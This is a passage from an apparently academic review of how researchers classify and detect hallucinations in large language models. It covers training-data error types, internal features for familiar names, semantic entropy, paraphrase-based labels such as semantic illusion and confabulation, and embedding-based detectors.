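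4. The user asked for evidence for a false claim, and fine-tuning had made the model likely to supply whatever people ask for. A neutral question about chloroquine would not have produced the reference.

The reference can't be found in any of the four cases, but the cases need different fixes. Cleaning the training data might prevent the model from copying a false reference, but it wouldn't help when retrieval fails. The origins can also combine, as when a user asks for evidence that doesn't exist on a subject the training data barely covers.

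### Tracing errors to the training data

The obvious way to test such an explanation is to search the training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, did this for errors from a large benchmark. They gave 10,923 prompts in nine tasks to 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and collected about 150,000 responses. Software split each response into small units, such as the title of a reference or the name of a software package, and checked each unit against an authority such as an index of scientific papers. As Liu and colleagues point out, this still identifies errors by comparing them with an external truth. The sorting by cause comes afterwards, and it uses three types:

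- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact there out of context.
- Type C: neither the correct nor the incorrect fact was in the training data.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. A large collection of web text probably includes news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that claim he was born in Kenya. Bang and colleagues list similar sources of error: missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy data, and faults in modelling.

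The results varied by task. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the data, which makes the error Type A. Ravichander and colleagues also asked models to write Python programs, some of which tried to load packages that do not exist in the official index. They searched large text collections for the invented names and found 28 of 73 for OLMo, a model with published training data, 13 of 25 for GPT-4 and 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B. They classed these as Type B.

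The data may have been accurate in these cases. When the researchers read some of the matching documents, they found names that belonged to a file in someone's own project, to an outdated package, or to a function inside a larger package. The model had used a name where it didn't apply, which is a different fault from repeating a false reference, although both count as Type B. A match also doesn't prove that the model got the name from that text. For example, one of the Llama models loaded a package called "container", a word that would appear in any large collection of text.

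The types also change their meaning between tasks. One task asks about meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. An error here is Type A if the data give both people's names with their dates of birth and death, and Type B if both names appear in one document. Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 such errors from each of three models and found that the names rarely appeared together, so the models were probably not repeating a false story. A model has to infer that the two men never met from the fact that Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Type A therefore means a missed inference in this task and a missed fact in the one about senators, so comparing the rates makes little sense.

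For summaries, the training data mattered much less. The researchers examined 100 hallucinated statements from the more capable models. Of these, 83 misrepresented the document in the prompt and 17 added outside material. Eleven of those 17 came from OLMo.

A more serious problem is that most developers still keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot assign these types to errors from most of the models people use. Of the eight models in the package search, only OLMo had published training data. The researchers instead searched C4, a public collection of web pages, for the Llama models and OpenWebText, another such collection, for the GPT models. Whether a name appears in these substitutes does not establish whether it was in the real data. OpenWebText is tiny compared with what GPT-4 likely trained on, so a search of it probably misses a lot. Even complete data would show only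 that a document was available to the model. Showing that the document caused the error would require training the model again without it, and Ravichander and colleagues leave that kind of test to future work.

The three types do not account for the user's request, although the benchmark contains good evidence that it matters. One task consists of 1,780 requests for references to support false claims, including the one about chloroquine. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of them, and about a third of those references did not exist. OLMo supplied references for 95%, and about three quarters did not exist. A model that declines such a request invents no references, however poor its training data. The researchers suggest that later training may explain why some models decline more often, a cause that searching the initial training text would not reveal.

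Type A also needs dividing, because a model may fail to store a fact from its training data, or may store it but fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares the first fault to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly. When they could reason before answering, the figure fell to 11–12%. Failures of recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Whether a model could recall a stored fact depended partly on how well known the fact was and partly on the direction of the question. If these results hold more widely, the invented reference from a current model is more likely to be a failure of recall than it would have been a few years ago, at least when a suitable paper exists. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases,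 so distinguishing them requires testing whether the model can reach the right answer at all.

### Data, training and inference

In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) divide the causes of hallucination among three stages: data, training, and inference (running the finished model). Their survey, which draws on 30 studies, describes each error as a sequence in which a root cause has no effect until some condition triggers it, and a recognisable kind of error follows.

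| Stage | Root cause | Trigger | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Biased data | Ambiguous or culturally sensitive prompt | Culturally or socially skewed output |
| Data | Low-quality data | No evidence or source to draw on | Fabricated facts, false citations |
| Data | Conflicting data | Uncertain context or disagreeing sources | Self-contradiction, unsupported claims |
| Training | Memorising examples instead of general patterns | Specialised or memorised prompt | Verbatim recall or a confident false continuation |
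| Training | Poor fine-tuning | Narrow or biased examples | Overconfident wrong answers |
| Training | A design that favours fluency | Long output without a source | Fluent false text |
| Inference | Conflicting input | Vague or contradictory prompt | Answers that change between prompts |
| Inference | Poor use of context | Long context | Irrelevant or fabricated responses |
| Inference | Going beyond the training data | Unfamiliar kind of question | Confident fabrication |
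| Inference | Method of choosing tokens | Always favouring the likeliest tokens | An early error that grows |

Always taking the most likely token, as in the last row, gives the right answer to the question about Australia's capital, but it fails when the most likely token is false. In the survey's example, a model writing a biography picks "doctor" for someone who was a lawyer, and everything after that builds on the mistake. The same setting can prevent an error or entrench one, depending on what the weights store, so neither the setting nor the stored association is the sole cause.

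This is why Lamba and colleagues allow their categories to overlap. They describe the three stages as an analytical abstraction and say that errors can pass from one stage to the next, as when incomplete data combine with an unstable way of choosing tokens. That seems right about how models work, but it means one error can fit several categories. The invented reference fits the row on low-quality data, where they list false citations, and also the rows on poor fine-tuning and on going beyond the training data. "Fluent false text" describes nearly every hallucination. Two people could therefore label the same error differently without either being wrong, which a rule against overlap is supposed to prevent.

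The table is more useful as a checklist for investigating an error than as a set of types to count. The survey doesn't estimate how common each cause is, and most rows rest on one representative study. The table's advantage over the search of training data is that it also covers fine-tuning and the prompt.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Researchers can also look for causes inside a model while it runs, which requires the weights but not the training data. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these patterns, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or tone.

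Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for features that mark whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. For each feature *j* they then computed

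$$s_j=f_j^{\text{known}}-f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known names on which the feature is active, and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown ones. They chose the feature whose *lowest* score across the four kinds of name was highest, so that a feature for famous basketball players alone could not win. Reversing the subtraction gave them a feature for unknown names. It responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

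The more important experiment altered these features. If *x* is the list of numbers at some point in the model and $d_j$ is the feature's pattern, the researchers replaced *x* with

$$x+\alpha d_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names. The unaltered chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model declined some of them. With the unknown-name feature added, it declined almost all. Pushing the known-name feature had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also reduced the attention that later parts of the model paid to the name, and those are the parts that fetch facts about it.

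These pushes were about twice the size of the existing activity, so they show that the feature can cause a refusal, not that it normally does. Better evidence comes from the reverse test, in which refusals fell sharply after the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-name pattern. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

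Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a related mechanism in which refusal is the default. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active at the start of any conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can find no record of such a player. Artificially strengthening the features for known answers makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

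This mechanism can fail and produce a false citation. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the refusal. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline. The model declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

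The Karpathy error had two causes. The model did not produce a paper he had written, and his familiar name suppressed the refusal that should have followed. Classifying errors only by whether the fact was in the training data would miss the second cause. But this is a single case, and the explanation is clearly incomplete, since activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

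Familiarity also limits what a model's internal state can reveal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by whether they depended on associations with the subject of the question. A model may answer that Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. For an obscure person, it may just give a plausible city. To tell these cases apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. They called an error associated if the shift exceeded the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 questions, Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

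Detectors trained on the model's internal activity separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a best AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for associated errors. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline to answer. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones, compared with 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

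The researchers set their cut-off using the correct answers, so associated errors had to resemble correct answers in that one respect. However, the resemblance also appeared when they corrupted the model's representation of the name, a test that played no part in the sorting. Internal activity therefore seems to show whether the model drew on an association or guessed without one, but mostly not whether the association is true. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects most viewed on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least viewed, so they may be a large share of the errors that ordinary users meet.

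### Types of error and types of question

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the most ambitious attempt to find different errors inside a model. They grouped the features of a small Gemma 2 model into 270 clusters, which they call parcels by analogy with maps of the brain. Each parcel has a label based on the texts that activate it most, such as "Binary Fact-Check" or "Country Identification". They then compared true and hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions.

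The patterns differed between the two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the fact-checking parcel was more active in true answers, by 47.8 on the researchers' scale, and the country parcel was more active in false ones, by 39.3. On NQ-Open, the country parcel was instead more active in true answers, by 39.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that errors on TruthfulQA come from too little checking of misleading associations, while those on NQ-Open come from poor coordination among the parts that retrieve facts.

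They also built a detector from these patterns. Across six benchmarks, it averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on the small model and 0.84 on a larger one, outperforming the detectors they compared it with. Strengthening some parcels and suppressing others made answers more accurate, which suggests that the patterns contribute to the errors rather than just accompany them.

This still doesn't show that there are two types of error. Each pattern belongs to one set of questions, and the sets differ in subject and wording as well as in the mistakes they provoke. Classifying errors by cause requires knowing whether an NQ-Open error caused by, for example, a misconception about a country looks like the other errors in NQ-Open or like those in TruthfulQA. Comparing whole question sets can't establish this. The labels could also mislead, because "Fact-Check" summarises the texts that activate a parcel, and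 the parcel may not check facts when the model answers a question.

A detector can appear to have found a sign of ignorance inside a model when it has only learned patterns in the questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) tried to predict the errors of Llama 3 8B from the questions alone, using a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters, far too few to hold much knowledge. This model reached an AUROC of between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. It could do so because some subjects were harder for Llama than others, and questions with two possible answers were easier to get right by luck.

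To measure what remained, Seo and colleagues subtracted the question-only model's AUROC score from that of a detector that used Llama's internal activity. On the ParaRel dataset, the internal detector scored 0.89 and the question-only model 0.83, a difference of 0.06. On subjects that had not appeared in training, the internal detector fell to 0.70 and the question-only model to 0.58, a difference of 0.13. Subtracting AUROC scores is a rough method, but the result suggests that internal activity carries some information about the particular model, and that much of the detector's original score came from the questions.

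This objection applies less to the known-name features, because Ferrando and colleagues required them to work across four kinds of name and changed the model's behaviour by altering them. For the two patterns in the parcels, a useful next test would be a comparison with a detector that sees only the questions. Sun and colleagues compared their detector with methods based on uncertainty, consistency between answers and the model's hidden activity, but none of these comparisons shows how much a detector could learn from the questions alone.

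## Classifying by how the error behaves under a test

Several groups define each type of error by a test procedure and its result. Anyone who can use the model can repeat the procedure, without access to the training data or weights and without first agreeing on what caused the error. The procedures involve asking the model the same question more than once. Some vary only the random choice of tokens between attempts, while others also change the wording, the instructions or the settings.

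### Asking the same question again

The best-known procedure comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on something irrelevant such as the random seed. In their example, someone asks a model for the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call errors of this kind confabulations, though other researchers give the word a different meaning. The procedure has three steps:

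1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, ten in the main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A second language model makes these judgements.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, $p_i$ is the share of answers that fall in group *i*, and the semantic entropy is

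$$SE=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Suppose six of the ten answers name G12C and four name G12D. The semantic entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten differed. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because entropy over exact wordings would also be high if the model phrased the same answer in ten different ways.

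The procedure doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so it can flag a risky question that nobody has checked. But it scores the question as a whole, so in the example the six correct answers get the same score as the four wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. They also adapted the method to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which they split into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled new answers to those questions.

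The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) also notes that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Its method lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

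A more serious limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors. They attribute consistent errors to other mechanisms, such as misconceptions in the training data, and think it unhelpful to group them with arbitrary ones.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, turned this into a classification. They compared the model's most likely answer with 15 random samples. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 responses meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if they did not. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than chance. The poor result on self-consistent errors almost follows from the definition, because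 an answer that never varies has an entropy of about zero whether it is right or wrong.

A detector trained on the model's internal activity does not rely on repeated sampling, yet its AUROC was also lower on self-consistent errors (0.75 to 0.86) than on inconsistent ones (0.86 to 0.96). Tan and colleagues also compared models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. If this trend continues in today's much larger models, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of their errors.

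### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may lack the fact or may be failing to recall it. Repeating the same prompt can't distinguish these cases, but changing the prompt might. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed a two-stage test for this. In the first stage, a model answers a question six times after seeing three worked examples. If all six answers are wrong, they classify the error as ignorance. If all six are right, they assume the model knows the answer and, in the second stage, ask again with a different prompt. They classify a wrong answer here as an error despite knowledge.

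They leave out questions with mixed results, which were rare. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 66.0% right on all six attempts, 30.6% wrong on all six, and 3.4% right on some attempts and wrong on others.

The second-stage prompts ranged from mild to misleading. One mild version told the model to be truthful and accurate. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this instruction it named the Arctic fox. The most misleading version included three other questions with false answers. Across all versions, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they knew. With the truthfulness instruction, the figure was 4% to 12%. The instruction might not have caused all of these errors, because those prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

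Simhi and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt asking for entirely factual answers regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. Part of this large difference comes from how the researchers selected the first group. The model had already answered those questions correctly under one prompt, so another change of prompt was likely to bring some of the correct answers back.

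In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later checked the labels more independently by altering the models' internal activity instead of the prompt. They averaged the activity during correct answers, subtracted the average during wrong ones, and added the difference while the model was answering. This adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors labeled as made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those labeled as made from ignorance. The labels therefore help predict how errors respond to a test other than the one that produced them. But if this reasoning is right, the second figure should have been near zero, so six wrong answers in a row do not prove that a model lacks a fact.

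*HACK* also adds a second axis, the model's certainty in its answer. Simhi and colleagues are most concerned about errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly, and they report rates of these between 9% and 43%. Semantic entropy could be low for such an error and so would not help detect it, but rewording the question could expose it.

### Semantic illusions in people

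In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) combine changes of wording, instruction and settings in a single test and sort wrong answers into three types. They call one type semantic illusion, after an error people make.

The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even though many of them know the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this error, known as the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981 with four such questions. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, yet people who knew the relevant facts still gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time. The illusion is stronger when the wrong name is more closely related to the right one, and it disappears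 when Moses is replaced with Nixon.

One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember, and Moses is similar enough to Noah to go unnoticed. Another is politeness, since people may notice the mistake and answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the politeness explanation by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Participants still chose the mistaken answer to an average of 9.74 of 20 distorted questions. This experiment didn't check whether each participant knew the facts, but the next one did. In two further experiments, participants could win or lose money depending on their answers. The money reduced the illusion only slightly, so laziness does not seem to explain much of it either.

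Kim and colleagues keep two features of the human semantic illusion: the person knows the fact, and can answer correctly when the question is reworded or even repeated. They use the term more loosely in that they don't require a misleading word in the question, as the Moses illusion does. They count a model's error on an ordinary trivia question as a semantic illusion if the model gets it right on another attempt. The term therefore describes a pattern of right and wrong answers without identifying the cause.

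### Three labels and their formal conditions

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and they count a response as confident if it doesn't openly express doubt. A false answer with "I'm not sure" attached at least gives the reader a reason to check it.

They found that researchers rarely make this distinction. They examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% included any factual error and the rest used the term for unfaithful or inconsistent output. They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before revealing their own scheme. Of these, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen said one of the most important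 dimensions for a classification is whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies it. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not checked whether rewording the question would fix the error.

The test starts with a question *Q*, its correct answer and the original prompt $c_0$. The experimenter prepares a set of other conditions, $\mathcal{V}(Q)$, which combine paraphrases of the question, different instructions and different ways of choosing tokens. None of them may add a hint. The response *r*(*c*) under condition *c* is correct, uncertain or a committed error. If the response to the original prompt is not correct, the question gets one of three labels, where *c* ranges over the original prompt and all the other conditions.

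| Label | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | $\exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c))$ | At least one attempt gives the right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | $\forall c:\ \neg\text{correct}(r(c))$, and $\exists c:\ \text{uncertain}(r(c))$ | No attempt is right, and at least one expresses doubt |
| Confabulation | $\forall c:\ \neg\text{correct}(r(c))\wedge\neg\text{uncertain}(r(c))$ | Every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt |

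Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They interpret a confabulation as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it, and a semantic illusion as a sign that the model can access the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. They add that the labels depend on the conditions tested. More attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper bound.

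The formal conditions do not quite match the definition of hallucination as confident error, because each label describes the whole set of attempts. If a model responds "I don't know" to the original prompt but answers one paraphrase correctly, the result counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore as a hallucination. A model might also answer the original prompt with a confident falsehood and express doubt under just one other condition, which would count as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

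The second case is common. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used up to 30 paraphrases of each question and five ways of choosing tokens. One labelling scheme used three instructions that asked only for an answer. The other added a fourth instruction, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With ten paraphrases, the shares of wrong answers were as follows.

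| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three and an invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When the researchers added the invitation, the model expressed uncertainty in most of the cases first labelled confabulations. In these cases it had answered the original prompt with a confident falsehood, and a user who asked the original question would still get that falsehood. The result is useful because it shows that the model would probably have declined to answer if someone had invited it to. But the third label, "not a hallucination", then describes what the model could have done and is misleading about what it did.

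### How much a single correct answer proves

One correct answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion, so lucky guesses matter. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of hitting the right answer by luck, the probability of at least one hit in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model knew none of the answers but had a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, ten attempts would relabel about 40% of its errors as semantic illusions, and thirty would relabel about 79%. A 5% chance is plausible for short factual questions, because many ask for a country, a year or a well-known name, and a model can often narrow the possibilities to a few.

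For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). If luck gave each attempt a 5% chance of success, five or more correct answers would occur less than 2% of the time, and four or more about 6% of the time. Luck at this level therefore can't explain the typical case. It could explain many of the cases below the median, since it would usually produce one or two correct answers in 30.

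A rate of 17% also doesn't show that the model knows the answer. A model that had narrowed a question to six equally likely candidates and picked one at random would do about as well. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the correct answer more probable on average, which is good evidence that the wording contained no hints, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses. A stricter test could require a minimum success rate, or require the right answer to appear more often than any single wrong one.

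The threshold for crediting a model with knowledge strongly affects the results. In the earlier two-stage test, Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six. Of the TriviaQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong at least once, it answered only about one in ten correctly on another of its six attempts. Kim and colleagues tested the same model, along with Gemma, and classed 62% of errors as semantic illusions. The question sets differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably arises because Kim and colleagues made more attempts, and more varied ones.

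Kim and colleagues show that their labels are fairly stable. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). The rate at which confabulations turned into semantic illusions levelled off, staying between 18% and 24%. If each attempt had the same independent 5% chance of correcting any confabulation, the rate would have kept climbing, so at least some confabulations must be much harder to correct. Llama's labels agreed across conditions 85% of the time, although its answers matched word for word only 34% of the time.

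On this basis they recommend using about ten paraphrases, always or almost always choosing the most likely token, and publishing the curve that shows the labels stabilizing. This takes little enough computation to be practical. Some errors near the boundary would still get the wrong label. If a model answers 17% of paraphrases correctly, ten independent attempts would all fail about 16% of the time, and at 13%, about 25% of the time. Stability also doesn't show what the labels mean, because a model that guesses correctly one time in six will keep doing so with a new set of paraphrases.

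### Detection and correction by type

The scheme predicts that low-effort changes to how a model generates its answer should reduce semantic illusions, whereas reducing confabulations should require new knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested this with 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The last column is the share of detected errors that a method then corrected.

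| Instructions used for labelling | Type | Errors missed | Detected errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Confabulation | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| Answer only | Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| Answer only | Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| With invitation to say "I don't know" | Confabulation | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| With invitation to say "I don't know" | Semantic illusion | 35.9% | 30.4% |
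| With invitation to say "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty | 30.8% | 0.4% |

The methods were best at detecting expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. A method could therefore get a good overall score largely by flagging questions on which the model would express uncertainty anyway. This is the best argument for reporting the three types separately, and it holds whether or not a semantic illusion reflects stored knowledge.

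The evidence that confabulations are harder to detect is weaker. Under the first scheme, these methods missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions, although across all 14 methods the detection rate was 6% lower for confabulations. A clear gap appears only under the second scheme, where confabulations make up 4% of errors, so the 50.4% figure comes from few questions. That figure also varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

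The best method depended on the type of error. Methods that look for doubt in the model's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst on confabulations, which contain no such wording. Among the methods based on uncertainty, those that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Those that use the model's internal activity were best at detecting and correcting confabulations.

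The gap in correction is much larger than the gap in detection. One could object that the definition guarantees this, since confabulations are by definition the errors that no change of prompt corrected. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only for labelling and gave the methods only the original prompt. The gap also appeared for methods that do no paraphrasing, such as those that alter how the model chooses tokens or that work on its internal activity.

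This reply answers only part of the objection. The labels still sort questions by whether the model ever produces the right answer, so almost anything that disturbs the model's output will sometimes produce that answer for a semantic illusion, but rarely for a confabulation. Re-asking alone corrected the median semantic illusion 13% to 17% of the time. A fair test would subtract the average success rate of re-asking on the same questions from the methods' 30% to find what the methods themselves contribute.

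Methods that add outside knowledge provide a better test, because the definition of a confabulation doesn't rule out correcting it with a supplied fact. These methods corrected about 20% of detected confabulations, far more than methods that worked during or after generation without outside knowledge, which fits the prediction. However, they also corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations, which was not predicted. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the missing fact. If so, a method could suit an error and still fail because it retrieved the wrong document.

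### The position of an answer among other texts

All of these tests need several answers, and the labels of Kim and Simhi also need the correct one, so they suit research better than live use. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, asks what software can determine from a question, a single answer and perhaps a source document. A program called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, which represents a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Its training places related texts close together. Marín defines three types of hallucination by where the answer falls:

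- Type I: the answer is closer to the question than to the document that should have informed it.
- Type II: the answer lies outside the region occupied by answers that suit the topic. Invented institutions and made-up mechanisms are examples.
- Type III: the answer lies inside that region but is wrong.

For Type I, the measure is a ratio of two angles,

$$SGI=\frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

where $\theta(r,q)$ is the angle between the response and the question, and $\theta(r,c)$ is the angle between the response and the document. A value below 1 means that the response stayed closer to the question. Marín tested this on 10,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on instruction. The ratio averaged 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for false ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The plain similarity between question and answer did better, at 0.94, but it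 doesn't indicate whether the answer made use of the document.

Marín suspected that false answers written on request are unusually easy to detect, so he built a different test set. One English-speaking non-expert answered 212 questions from memory in nine fields, including programming, medicine, finance and law. Marín paired each answer with a verified one of similar length. Some of the answers are inventive. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person said it corrects protein folding, but it actually cuts DNA.

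He then counted how often the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. Across four encoders, it happened 69% to 78% of the time for the person's answers and 88% to 97% of the time for HaluEval. A detector's score on HaluEval is therefore likely to overstate how well it will do elsewhere. Software trained to judge whether one text follows from another, a standard alternative, scored 57.5% on the person's answers.

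Marín attributes the high HaluEval scores to traces that the instruction to lie leaves in the text, but one of his results counts against this. When he instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write false answers to the same 212 questions, the score for those answers was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the person's. HaluEval's false answers may be easier to spot because they differ from the correct ones in other ways. With most of the encoders, they were much further from their correct counterparts than the person's or Claude's false answers were.

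Detection also varied by subject. It reached 87.8% in fields where most questions are about how the world works. False explanations in these fields tend to use words from a neighbouring topic, as in the CRISPR answer. Detection was 56.9% in fields where answers follow a fixed template. In one such answer, the person described GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows sharing a value, as a way of splitting a query among several machines. The answer is wrong, but its structure and vocabulary are much like those of a correct one.

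Type III is the extreme case. An encoder gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" similar positions as answers to the question about Australia's capital, because its training ignores which related texts are true. Marín tested the prediction on TruthfulQA, which pairs each of its 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. His measure for answers without a source document compares the direction from question to answer with the average direction for verified pairs. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. Simple similarity between question and answer scored 0.37, because the false answers tended to be closer to the questions than the true ones.

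Marín concludes that a detector of this kind cannot in principle catch Type III errors, but elsewhere he calls this a working hypothesis without a formal proof. The caution is justified, since a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings scored 0.73. He says the classifier probably learned style, because TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged. That is plausible, but testing it would require true and false answers matched for length and tone. Even if he is right, the limit applies to sentence encoders, not to detectors that look up facts such as the capital of Australia.

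The scheme does not clearly separate Type II from Type III. Marín defines the region of suitable answers by shared vocabulary, names and sentence structure, but he does not specify how to measure its edge. He uses the 212 answers to test Type II, yet the one about GROUP BY fits his description of Type III better. His measure outperformed the entailment software on one set of expert-labelled claims but did worse on a set of biographies, and he attributes the difference to the biographies containing both types. Without a measured boundary, other researchers could not independently sort the errors in those biographies to check his explanation.

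## Classifying by likeness to human error

Kim and colleagues took the names "semantic illusion" and "confabulation" from research on people, but they assign those names using a test that doesn't rely on psychology. Other researchers want to use the psychological findings too. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people come to make confident false statements, so a label such as "suggestibility", unlike "extrinsic hallucination", is linked to findings about when people make the error and how they avoid it.

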